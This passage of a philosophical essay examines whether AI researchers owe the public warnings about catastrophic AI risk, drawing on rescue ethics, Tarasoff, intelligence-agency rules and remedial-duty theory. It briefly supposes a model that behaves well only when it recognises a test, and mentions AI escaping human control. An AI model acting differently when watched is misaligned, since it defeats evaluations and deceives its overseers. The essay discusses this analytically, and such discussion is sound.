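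Pummer adds that the permission has conditions. Suppose you could lose an arm saving one stranger, or lose the same arm saving both that stranger and another. You may refuse to save anyone, but it would be wrong to lose the arm and save only one, since saving the other would require no further sacrifice. This matters for researchers who resign in protest. Perhaps nobody could have demanded that they give up their shares, but once they have, explaining why they left may require little further sacrifice. If so, what they have already given up doesn't excuse their silence. The same reasoning counts against giving a vague warning when a specific one would take no more effort and reveal nothing dangerous.

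Another problem is that the sacrifices involved in easy rescues can add up. If you saved a drowning child every morning on your way to work, each rescue would only get your shoes wet, but after a year you would have lost your job. Pummer thinks that what a person sacrifices over a whole life matters as well as what each rescue requires. Scanlon also meant his Rescue Principle to take account of past sacrifices, so that it would not demand unlimited ones. This helps with the question the climate scientists left open, whether a duty to warn continues for as long as the public fails to act. A professor who has given forty interviews about AI may reasonably decline another, but her interviews don't excuse a colleague who has given none, even if everyone is tired of the subject.

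### When speaking could cost a career

Many researchers would risk their careers by giving a warning. On Singer's weak version, that risk is enough to cancel the duty. Scanlon's "moderate" sacrifice might include an awkward month at work or a missed promotion, but probably doesn't extend to never working in the field again. Later sections discuss how likely that is and what the law does about it.

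The objection succeeds only for some people and some ways of speaking. We should count only what a person would lose by giving the least burdensome warning that would do some good. Joining a thousand colleagues in signing a letter is usually safer than writing one alone, and Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after speaking in their own names. The professor has tenure and would lose little more than an afternoon.

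If even the least damaging useful warning would ruin the researcher, the duty of easy rescue does not apply, and anyone who thinks the researcher must still speak needs another ground. Rescuing swimmers is a lifeguard's job, for example, which gives her a ground for entering heavy surf that a passer-by lacks.

### When others have already warned

By September 2026 the public had heard warnings from Leike, Sharma, Coxon and many others. A researcher who kept quiet could say that another warning was unnecessary.

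Singer argues that you may have less left to do if other people have already helped, but not if they merely could help. Bystanders who ignore a child drowning in a pond don't excuse you from saving her. Similarly, if everyone in Singer's position really did give £5 to refugees, the refugees would have enough and he would need to give only £5. Since the others won't all give, the refugees will still be short, and his sixth pound will still relieve suffering.

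Some philosophers disagree. They think bystanders share the responsibility for a rescue, so each owes only a fair share of the work and has at most a weaker duty to make up for those who do nothing. This disagreement hardly matters for warnings, because one clear public statement is a modest share by any standard, and a researcher who has said nothing hasn't done their share.

It is harder to say when other people's warnings leave a researcher with nothing left to do. People judge a warning partly by how many informed people agree with it, so a second voice can help in a way that a second rescuer can't once a child is out of the pond. Hubinger and Marks may have done more good by backing Coxon up than Coxon could have done by posting again. Silence also affects what people believe. If two researchers at a company raise the alarm and five hundred say nothing, an outsider may reasonably guess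 that most of the five hundred disagree. If they don't, each of them could correct a mistake that their silence helps to sustain.

Once the public knows roughly how many researchers are worried and why, another signature on a warning adds very little, so a general duty to help no longer requires it. The researcher would then do more good by offering something new, such as evidence or an explanation that a particular audience can follow.

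### When nobody can name the victims

Rescuing the child in the pond saves one particular child, while a warning about AI protects people in general by making harm less likely. Philosophers call these people *statistical* victims, and many of us feel less obliged to help them than to help someone we can see.

The label is slightly misleading in the case of extinction, because if AI killed everyone, the victims would include everyone the researcher knows by name. The uncertainty is about whether they will die and whether the warning would help.

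Scanlon's theory, contractualism, strengthens the objection because it compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. In the calculation above, a single warning lowers each person's chance of being killed by 1 in 20 million. Hardly anyone would give up an evening to reduce their own risk by so little. It seems to follow that none of the eight billion people has a strong enough complaint to require the researcher to give up an evening.

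A case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a problem with comparing people's chances of harm one person at a time. A hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, but Z will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If Z does nothing, the mine will certainly injure one of the workers, and the injury will be ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1 percent chance of being injured, so on this comparison Z has the biggest complaint and may leave the mine alone, but most people think Z should disarm it.

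The mine is not a perfect parallel, because someone in the field is sure to get hurt, whereas a single warning about AI will almost certainly save nobody. A better reply is that Scanlon's theory tests general principles rather than single acts. Suppose 10,000 people could each give a warning by giving up one evening, and each warning did as much good as the one in the earlier calculation. Together they would cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.95 percent, which lowers every living person's chance of being killed by 1 in 2,000. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that left them with that much extra risk so that 10,000 people could each keep a free evening. Later warnings probably do less good than earlier ones, so the real reduction would probably be smaller, but the objection would hold even if it were much smaller.

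### If everyone has the duty, what is special about researchers?

The duty of easy rescue applies to anyone who believes in the danger, has some reason to, and can warn people with little sacrifice. That includes dentists and pop singers as well as AI researchers, so the duty fails the first test for a special duty.

The general duty might still fall mostly on researchers, as it would on the only person in the street who can smell gas. Two works on rescue help show when this would be so. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* distinguishes a duty to rescue, which requires one particular act, from a duty to help the needy, which lets a person choose how to help. The passer-by at the pond has to pull this child out now, while someone moved by world poverty may choose between giving money, volunteering and lobbying. *Reason for Rescue*, a dissertation, argues against Singer that the duty should extend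 only to people who depend on you in particular, a condition it calls *unique dependence*.

Hundreds of other people could say what the training engineer could, and most of it is in published research, so the public doesn't depend on him in particular. He therefore seems to have the second kind of duty, which leaves him a choice. He could meet it by warning people, working on safety or giving money to a hospital. People listen to him because of his job title, which gives him a better reason than a dentist has to choose warning, but doesn't make silence wrong if he is already doing as much good in another way.

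If a professor can explain the danger with an authority that few people have, journalists return her calls, and she would lose almost nothing by speaking, she is better placed to warn the public than an engineer who works every day to make the models stronger. Under the duty of easy rescue, she therefore has a stronger duty to warn than the engineer, even if she has never worked for an AI company. Anyone who thinks the engineer's duty should be stronger probably believes that helping to build the models matters in itself.

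The evaluator's position differs from those of the professor and the dentist because the public can't get her unpublished test results from anyone outside the company.

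## Does knowing about unreleased AI systems create a duty to tell?

The public will learn the evaluator's test results only if she, a colleague or the company discloses them. According to the argument from privileged knowledge, when other people's safety depends on someone in this way, that person has a duty to speak.

Dependence doesn't always create a duty. Readers depend on a novelist to find out how a series ends, but she is still free to leave it unfinished. The argument therefore needs a principle about which kinds of dependence create duties, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin offered one in 1985.

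### Goodin on vulnerability

Most people think they owe more to their children, friends and clients than to strangers, and the usual explanation is that they took on these duties voluntarily. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argued instead that these duties come from the other person's vulnerability. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online essay about his book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, he holds that people have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to their choices or dependent on them. In the essay's example, an airline passenger stops breathing, and someone aboard who knows how to resuscitate him has more responsibility to help than a philosopher who doesn't.

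Latham (2023) explains the rule in *Vulnerability Ethics, Abortion, and Organ Donation* with the example of a father who has only enough money to feed his children and walks past a beggar. Someone else might feed the beggar, but probably nobody else will feed the children, so they are more vulnerable to what he does with the money. How much a person owes someone depends partly on whether anyone else would help.

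On this view, the evaluator owes the public more than the training engineer does. Only a few people could reveal her test results, and donating to a hospital wouldn't make up for her silence, because it wouldn't help the people who need to know those results.

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that this is the duty of easy rescue with fewer people able to help. A cleaner who found the results in a wastepaper basket would be in much the same position as the evaluator, so the duty belongs to whoever has the information, whether or not they do AI research. It is also an odd sort of special duty, because the evaluator would owe her warning to everyone, whereas Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, describes special duties as binding particular people to particular other people, as with parents and children. Still, the argument identifies a small group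 of insiders and gives a reason why they can't leave the warning to somebody else.

Latham objects that Goodin's rule asks far too much. Any couple thinking of having a child could instead spend the money on mosquito nets for existing children who are vulnerable to malaria, so the rule would never let them have one. This is a serious problem for the rule as a complete theory of what people owe each other. It is less serious in the evaluator's case, because few people have information like hers, and her duty to reveal a result ends once the result is out.

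### What outsiders can't find out

The argument also depends on AI companies knowing important things about safety that the public doesn't. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, asserted this in a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). The signatories wrote that the companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked, and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They thought that, until governments oversaw the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

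They asked the companies for four things:

1. to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money that people had already earned;
2. to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
3. to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets;
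4. not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public.

These are requests for a right, and the letter never claims that employees have a duty to use it. This disappointed the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, who complained in *The Open Letter* that the signatories were worrying about a piece of paper they had signed instead of warning people about the dangers. He added that they could write books if OpenAI took all their money. This is a bit unfair, because the letter does list the dangers, including human extinction. But it contains no test result or incident that outsiders didn't already know about, so any signatory who knew of one had not yet passed it on. The best defence of the signatories is that winning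 protection for everyone makes it easier for the next person to reveal something specific.

A year later, a group of academics reporting at the request of California's governor agreed that outsiders lacked important information. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas": how companies acquire data, keep their systems safe and secure, and test models before release, and how the models affect society afterwards. They recommended protecting whistleblowers as one remedy.

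### Which secrets does a warning need?

Much of what AI companies keep confidential has nothing to do with danger. Inside knowledge that might matter to the public falls roughly into four kinds: test results and incidents, the capabilities of unreleased models, company plans, and beliefs that colleagues share only in private.

Test results and incidents make the best material for a warning. They have already happened, so other people can check them, and an insider can usually describe them without explaining how to build the model. The evaluator's result matters especially because it casts doubt on other results. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the company's published safety scores may overstate its safety, and readers of those scores have no way of knowing.

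The capabilities of an unreleased model show how close a danger is. The public often learns about them anyway once the company releases the model, in which case an early warning gives people only a few months' extra notice. The extra notice would be longer if the company used the model privately for a long time, for instance to do its own research. But revealing a capability can also add to the danger, because a rival that hears what is possible may hurry to copy it.

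Company plans matter when somebody could still change them. The Franck Report was written when it was because its signatories knew that their government meant to bomb Japan without warning. The evaluator would be in a similar position if she learned that her company intended to release the model without fixing the problem she had found.

The last kind of privileged knowledge is what colleagues believe but say only in private. Coxon claims that executives privately admit to fear, and Marks has remarked that more senior staff are more concerned. No outsider could get this from a published paper, and it is the only privileged knowledge that the training engineer certainly has. Colleagues may have spoken in confidence, but a researcher can describe the general mood without naming anyone, and can always report his own opinion.

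A general alarm requires disclosing only beliefs. Anyone at the company who thinks it true can warn that "many of us who build this are frightened." People who want to check the claim, or to write a rule that would help, also need to know about test results, incidents or plans. Hardly any warning requires disclosing the model's code or how the company trained it.

### The therapist's duty

The best-known legal duty to reveal a secret arose from a murder in Berkeley, California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman Moore could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. The officers detained him, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine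 Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

Her parents gave that account when they sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that they could pursue the therapists for failing to warn. Once a therapist concludes, or by the standards of his profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person, he must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning her or someone likely to tell her, or calling the police. He may break the patient's confidence only as far as necessary, and must do so discreetly.

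The therapists argued that patients would stop confiding in them. The court took this seriously, but held that the privilege of confidentiality "ends where the public peril begins".

*Tarasoff* shows that a duty to warn can override a promise of secrecy, but gives little support to the idea that knowledge of a danger alone creates the duty. The campus police also knew about Poddar, and had even made him promise to keep away from Tarasoff, yet the court ruled that they had no duty to warn her. This was because they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, whereas Moore had one with Poddar as his therapist. The court left open whether being able to foresee the harm could ever be enough by itself.

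### The spy's duty

American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn that arises from what they know. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 191 in July 2015. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), the duty applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat to intentionally kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must then warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and the agency needs no prior relationship with the victim.

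The exceptions are broad. Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) lists six. An agency need not warn people who:

- already know of the specific threat;
- are at risk only because they joined an armed conflict;
- are reasonably suspected of terrorism, drug trafficking or violent crime;
- could not receive the warning without undue danger to American personnel, sources, methods or operations;
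- could not receive it without similar danger to those of a foreign government that supplied the information;
- cannot be reached in any reasonable way.

Techdirt suspected that Clapper had written the rule down mainly to record when agencies could stay silent. The agencies seem to have taken on the duty voluntarily, since the laws the directive cites don't mention it. But Congress has since built on it in Title 50, §3374 of the U.S. Code, which relies on the directive's procedures and responds mainly to Iranian plots against Americans.

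In northern Iraq in 1995, twenty years before the directive, an intelligence officer named Rick Francona had to warn an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. Francona arrived with a heavily armed CIA team, which he said was from the State Department. The missionary asked for more specific information, though Francona thought the warning was already specific enough.

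Francona told the missionary the CIA's conclusion but not how the agency had reached it. The evaluator could likewise describe what the model did without revealing how it works or how she designed the test. But the missionary had to trust armed strangers who had just lied about who they were, so it was reasonable for him to want more detail. Readers who hear from an AI researcher that everyone may die can also reasonably want to know why.

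### A danger to everyone

A one in ten chance that AI will kill most of humanity within a decade wouldn't trigger either duty. The directive requires a specific, impending threat of an intentional attack, and nobody at the company means to kill anyone. *Tarasoff* requires a dangerous patient and a victim whom the therapist can identify.

Intent shouldn't matter much morally, since neighbours should hear about a gas leak even if nobody caused it on purpose. It matters more that the danger is vague and threatens everyone. The missionary could leave Iraq, and Tarasoff could have stayed with relatives, but one person can't do much to escape an AI catastrophe. People could use a warning mainly by acting together, for instance by voting or pressing for new laws.

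The California court considered a threat to an unnamed victim in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a juvenile offender into his mother's care, although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority ruled that the county had no duty to warn of nonspecific threats against nonspecific victims. California had more than 300,000 people on probation in a year, and the majority feared that parents would stop listening if officials announced every offender who might be violent. It also reasoned that most parents already told their children to beware of strangers.

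AI researchers don't issue warnings by the hundred thousand, though theirs can lose force with repetition too.

Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that being unable to identify the victim may change what reasonable care requires, but doesn't remove the duty to take care. The county could at least have told the boy's mother, who might then have watched her son closely and kept him away from small children. Tobriner's view is more convincing, at least morally, because it would be strange if the county had to do less when the boy threatened a whole street than when he threatened one child. An AI company's board, or a regulator with the power to delay a release, could act on a warning as the mother could have. Telling them may do more good than telling millions of people who have no such power.

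### The promise to keep quiet

The evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement, and that promise gives her a reason not to disclose the result. Her company can also argue that she knows about the result only because she made the promise. If evaluators regularly revealed what they found, companies might hire fewer of them or show them less, and the public would end up knowing less.

Poddar's therapist could have said the same, since patients confide in therapists because they expect secrecy. The court still thought a life outweighed that secrecy. Commercial secrecy is also usually less important than a patient's privacy. But a public statement reaches every competitor, while a therapist's warning reaches only one or two people, so the evaluator has good reason to reveal only what the warning requires.

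Goodin's rule suggests another way to weigh the promise. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a companion to the essay on his principle, explains that he applies the rule to promises and contracts as well as to families and professions. If promises bind people because others rely on them, then both the company and the public are vulnerable to the evaluator's choice. The company might lose some sales or a technical advantage if she speaks, while members of the public might lose their lives if she stays silent. Someone who thinks promises bind simply because people make them will give the agreement more weight. But the public never agreed to it, and two people can't cancel what one of them owes a third by making a deal between themselves.

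So the promise gives her a strong reason to leave out trade secrets and to try the board or a regulator first, as the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted, but much less reason to tell nobody. It hardly restricts the engineer, because he can say what he believes about published research without revealing anything confidential.

### Did Coxon tell the public anything new?

Some journalists complained that Coxon had revealed no secrets. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted proof of specific acts of negligence that could be corrected. If a duty to tell comes from privileged knowledge, and Coxon had none to share, he can't have been fulfilling that duty.

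But insiders' beliefs were news even to people who follow the subject. The computer scientist Cal Newport had heard alarming claims from departing employees before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that the replies from Hubinger and Marks shocked him more than Coxon's resignation, because current employees were confirming what Coxon had said. The three changed a well-informed outsider's view of the company without publishing a document.

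Forlini also sees a possible advantage in the vagueness, since other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to have proof. That is plausible, but it doesn't excuse someone who has specific facts from sharing them. If Coxon had none, then under this argument he had little duty beyond telling the public what his colleagues thought.

### When companies publish the danger themselves

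A researcher could also point out that his employer has already told the public about the risks. The 2024 letter quotes OpenAI as promising to act as though the risks were existential, and Anthropic as warning that a highly capable system with the wrong goals could have "dire" consequences. Disclosure laws and Anthropic's share prospectus have since made more information public.

The evaluator would no longer have a duty to reveal her results if a company published them in full, but she still would if it only admitted in general terms that AI is risky. Directive 191 makes an exception for people who already know about a threat, but only if they know about the specific threat. A missionary in Iraq presumably knows that the country is dangerous, but that is no reason to keep quiet about a plot to kill him. Similarly, someone who has read that advanced AI could be catastrophic still doesn't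 know that a particular model has learned to behave well during tests.

Companies also choose most of what they publish, and they may prefer describing distant dangers in general terms to reporting a recent embarrassing failure. An insider who sees that the published account leaves out something important has a better reason to speak than one who would only repeat what is already public.

### Can builders forecast catastrophe?

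Building a system and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. Justice Stanley Mosk made a similar point about psychiatrists in his partial dissent in *Tarasoff*. He thought that being able to diagnose a mental illness doesn't make someone good at predicting which patients will kill. He accepted that Moore might have had a duty because Moore had predicted violence, but he didn't want courts to blame therapists for failing to predict it.

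Rare events are particularly hard to predict. The majority in *Thompson* quoted an example in which 1 person in 1,000 will kill, and a test correctly classifies 95 percent of killers and 95 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, the test would correctly flag 95 of the 100 killers but wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged would kill anyone. AI researchers have no test nearly that accurate for predicting the end of the world, and no past cases to try one on.

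Newport doesn't believe the agents these companies build from language models can become superintelligent on their own, and he says many computer scientists outside Silicon Valley agree with him. He suspects that a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation drives many of the people inside these companies. If that belief attracts people to the companies, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems.

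All this is a good reason for researchers to be modest about their forecasts and for the public to treat them with caution. But the evaluator saw her test result and didn't have to predict it, so it isn't affected. A warning that may be wrong can also be worth giving if it would do little harm. In *Tarasoff*, professional bodies told the court that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than they are right. The court replied that warning someone unnecessarily does far less harm than locking up a patient unnecessarily, so it requires less certainty. Likewise, a researcher needs stronger evidence to demand a worldwide ban on new models than to ask a company to publish its test results.

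Insiders' beliefs can matter even if their forecasts are wrong. Newport rejects the claim that AI will become superintelligent, yet he was angry to learn that people who believe it are still building AI, and he suggested that Congress might need to act. Many people would want to know if an airline's engineers thought its planes had a one in ten chance of crashing. Even if the engineers turned out to be bad at estimating, the airline would still be putting passengers on planes that its own staff thought were dangerous.

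### What is left to tell

The public has known in outline since September 2026 that many people at AI companies fear a catastrophe. An insider's knowledge now creates a duty to tell only if it adds something important, such as a reason to think that the danger is closer than the company admits or that a particular safeguard doesn't work.

The evaluator has that kind of knowledge, but she doesn't necessarily have to warn the public first, because *Tarasoff* and Directive 191 both allow people to fulfill the duty by telling someone who can protect the victim. If her company's board or a regulator can delay the release and takes her seriously, telling them may be enough. If nobody with the power to act will listen, only the public is left to tell, and her duty to do so becomes much stronger. Her teammates have seen the same results, but that excuses her only once one of them has made the facts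 known.

The chief executive can get all four kinds of information and can usually release the company's secrets without breaking a promise to it. The engineer has little to add beyond his own opinion, which mattered more before so many colleagues gave theirs. The professor has never seen an unreleased model, so she has no duty of this kind.

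## Does helping to create a danger oblige a person to warn of it?

A man is wheeling a piano across a footbridge when its weight breaks a plank that looked sound. Nobody could blame him for the hole. But it is getting dark, and people will soon be walking home over the bridge, so he has to block the way or put up a sign, even if it makes him late for his next job. A passer-by who notices the hole should do something too, but can leave once the man has started on the sign.

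The man has a *remedial duty* (philosophers also call it a rectificatory duty), a duty to reduce, repair or warn of a danger one helped to create. If AI researchers have such a duty, it could explain why the training engineer owes the public more than a dentist does, even though the engineer knows few secrets. It could also apply to the professor, who has never seen an unreleased model.

### What American law requires

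American law usually lets bystanders keep quiet about a danger to strangers, as Bachar (2024) explains in *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, but it treats people who created the risk differently. Under Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, anyone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at the time.

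In Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom gives several examples of people who innocently create a danger and learn of it later. A doctor fits a patient with a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone knows it is dangerous. Once the danger comes to light, the doctor has to warn her. Mel lends his car to a neighbour on Friday afternoon. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish, but he says nothing, and on Saturday the neighbour crashes. Mel may be liable, even though he was blameless when he handed over the keys.

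Manufacturers have a similar duty. If a product seems safe when they sell it but later turns out to carry a significant risk, they may have to warn the people who bought it. In October 2016, after many reports of burning phones, Samsung stopped making the Galaxy Note 7 and told owners to switch theirs off. It later traced the fires to faulty batteries from two suppliers. Samsung had to warn its customers even though other companies had made the batteries.

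Section 39 covers only harm that is characteristic of the conduct. In one of the Restatement's examples, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, distracted by his team's defeat, falls down the stairs. Bill has no duty under this rule to help him, because taking someone to a game doesn't create a characteristic risk of falling. The same limit would exclude the electrician who wired an AI company's offices, but not the people who train the models, because if highly capable AI escapes human control, that will be a characteristic risk of building it.

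The engineer is unlikely to be sued under this rule for staying silent. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025), in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, found that 31 jurisdictions had adopted the rule but that courts often failed to mention it in cases where it applied. The duty to warn about products also falls on the company that sells them rather than on its engineers. But this legal tradition rarely requires strangers to help each other, so its exception for people who created the danger is still significant.

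### Does the duty require fault?

The political philosopher David Miller distinguishes three ways of being responsible for harm. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, explains them with examples:

- *Causal responsibility* means only that someone was part of the chain of events. A woman in a vintage dress waits at a traffic light, and a passing driver crashes because she looks like his long-lost love. She owes nobody anything for that.
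- *Outcome responsibility* means that the harm came from a person's own choice, though they may not deserve blame for it. Someone lights a bonfire with all reasonable precautions, and a freak gust of wind sets fire to the neighbour's shed. The person should apologise and pay for the shed.
- *Moral responsibility* means that the person is at fault, like a driver who knows he has seizures and drives anyway.

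Miller holds that outcome responsibility can be enough to create a remedial duty. Montero (2008) disagrees in *Global deprivation—whose duties?*, arguing that people who cause a bad situation have a special responsibility to bear its burdens only if they caused it by violating a duty.

Montero may be right about who should pay to repair the footbridge, since the village ought to have replaced a rotten plank. It is much harder to believe that the man can walk away without leaving a sign. *Reparative Justice* (2018) holds that a person's behaviour must be faulty enough to make it morally better for them to bear the costs than for the victims or innocent third parties to do so. This suggests a reason to treat the two duties differently, since it might take a good deal of fault to make someone pay for a new bridge, but hardly any to make them spend ten minutes putting up a cardboard sign. Fault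 therefore seems to matter more to how much a contributor owes than to whether they owe a warning.

### Before anyone is hurt

Philosophers who write about remedial duties mostly discuss damage that people have already suffered, such as poisoned rivers and poverty, but a duty to act can also begin before anyone is harmed. The man on the bridge has to act because nobody has fallen through the hole yet. Section 39 is also about a continuing risk, and Mel's duty to tell his neighbour began on Friday night, before the crash. These cases count against a researcher who says that there is nothing to remedy yet because AI hasn't killed most of humanity.

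People can make amends after many ordinary accidents, as the person with the bonfire can by buying a new shed. But nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so if those who contribute to that danger have any duty to remedy it, they have to act beforehand.

Zellentin discusses a comparable case, large-scale geo-engineering to counteract climate change. She argues that people who try something they know they don't understand take "a deliberate gamble with regard to the well-being of others" and can't later excuse themselves by saying they didn't know the exact risks. She thinks they should keep investigating the risks, set aside resources to help anyone they harm, and take some responsibility for people who had no say in the decision.

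She also sees a problem with making innovators pay for every unintended harm, because many useful innovations would become too expensive to attempt. And if geo-engineering were the only way to prevent a disaster, it would be unfair to leave all the liability with whoever tried it. Some people at AI companies defend their work similarly, arguing that somebody will build powerful AI, so a careful company should do it first. But these are objections to making people pay for the damage. Giving a warning is a much smaller burden, and people who take the risk can do it and still go ahead.

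### Is it a stronger duty than the duty to help?

The philosopher Christian Barry discusses what he calls the contribution principle, that people are responsible for addressing severe hardship to the extent that they have contributed to it. Many philosophers who argue this way think contributors have a stricter duty than people who are merely able to help. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, assumes this without claiming to have proved it. The footbridge example supports it, since the man with the piano should miss his next job if necessary, while few people would demand as much of the passer-by.

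Barry, in *Applying the Contribution Principle*, thinks that anyone who even suspects they may have contributed substantially to other people's suffering should make an effort to help. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, but Barry thinks that when people aren't sure how much they contributed, ethics should favour those who are suffering.

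Barry's argument would cover an engineer who can't tell how much his improvements to a model mattered. But Barry was writing about people who were certainly suffering, while with AI both the harm and the engineer's contribution to it are uncertain. The suspicion that someone has contributed to a possible disaster is a poor reason to demand that he give up his career, but it may be reason enough to ask him for a public statement.

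Miller doesn't think contributing to a bad situation settles by itself who must remedy it. Under his *connection theory*, which he developed for nations, six kinds of link to a bad situation can support a duty to remedy it. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, lists them as causal, outcome and moral responsibility, benefiting from the situation, being able to put it right, and sharing a community with the victims. None of them always takes priority, and Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, notes that Miller relies on intuition to weigh them and offers no algorithm.

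Dzah argues that a duty should go first to someone able to carry it out. If six-year-old Joe scatters toys across the living room but is too ill to tidy up, his parents should ask one of his sisters instead. Ability matters less for warnings because almost anyone can give one. The dentist and the engineer can both write a public statement, and they belong to the same threatened community, but the engineer has a stronger duty because he also helped to cause the danger.

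### People who train the models now

The engineer knows about the danger, since he thinks there is about a one in ten chance that AI will kill most of humanity. That also makes him unlike the person with the bonfire, who took a reasonable risk. He might still deny that he is at fault, perhaps because he believes that his company makes a catastrophe less likely than its rivals would. If he is right, he may not deserve blame for working there, but he still chose to help build the models knowing what might happen. He also adds a little to the danger every day he works, unlike the man with the piano, who broke one plank by accident.

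*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers a way to compare the engineer's responsibility with other people's. What an AI system does depends on a series of human decisions: what goal to give it, how to train it, where to deploy it, what to ask it, and how to respond when it causes harm. Hilbert argues that everyone involved has a duty of care, which grows with how specific their intentions were and how easy the harm was to foresee. He is mainly concerned with legal liability for harms such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, and he assigns responsibility for training to the developer. But the same scale seems reasonable for individuals. The engineer would then have more responsibility than a customer who asks a model for a recipe, and less than the executives who decide what to build.

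An AI researcher's share in creating a danger may be tiny, and somebody else might have done the same work. These objections are about how much the researcher contributed, and they need a separate answer.

### Pioneers who didn't foresee it

The professor published her training method fifteen years ago without thinking about danger. In the lecture *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) considers a factory owner who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it is harmful. When the damage is discovered, the owner has to clean it up or compensate the victims. Miller allows for exceptions if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the process also brought large benefits to the wider community. The professor could plausibly claim both exceptions.

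Miller also thinks that many early contributors to climate change are unlike the factory owner, because their emissions did little harm until later generations added much more. He contrasts them with ten travellers who hire one camel to carry their heavy bags across a desert. The camel collapses only when the ninth person loads hers, but all ten share the responsibility, since each could have predicted that the others would add their bags. Early emitters couldn't predict what their successors would do, and their successors could have chosen differently.

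The political theorist Joseph Chan objects with another example. One group of people has long used a fallen tree to cross a ravine for trade, and a second group has crossed it only in medical emergencies. When the second group starts trading too, both discover that the tree is giving way. Chan thinks the first group should pay most of the cost of a new bridge. Miller replies that this assumes every crossing weakened the tree. If the tree would have lasted indefinitely under the old pattern of use, the groups might reasonably split the cost.

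The professor's method contributed to a danger only when companies used it to train enormous models, so on Miller's reasoning her remedial duty is weak. The duty is stronger for a pioneer who is still publishing better training methods in 2026, because she can predict very well what the companies will do with them.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, accepts more responsibility than this argument would assign him. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter from October, he writes that his work helped lead to the present danger. He also admits to years of "motivated reasoning", in which he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, told himself that any catastrophe was remote, and assumed that others would find a solution in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT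 came out and now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened sooner.

That makes it harder for Bengio to plead ignorance, since Miller's test is what a person should have known. Even so, Bengio may be too hard on himself. Much of the field also thought the danger was remote, and he had a reason to stress his own failure because he was writing to persuade other researchers to face something he had avoided.

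Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself by thinking that somebody else would have done it. In October 2024, after winning a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, he distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt about doing something you knew was wrong, and regret about something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said his was the second kind. In Miller's terms, Hinton accepts outcome responsibility but not moral responsibility, while Bengio seems to accept some of both.

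Neither man's story shows that helping to create a danger creates a duty to warn of it. When Bengio explains why he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks, he mentions his children and grandchildren, a reason that people who had no part in building AI could also give. But his past work gives him an unusual audience. He addresses the letter to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work, and they may take his doubts more seriously than a stranger's.

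### Safety researchers

The evaluator took her job to make AI safer, but safety work can also make a product easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety did much to develop this method, which also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Similarly, mending the handrail on a bridge that has a hole in its deck makes the bridge safer, but may also encourage more people to cross.

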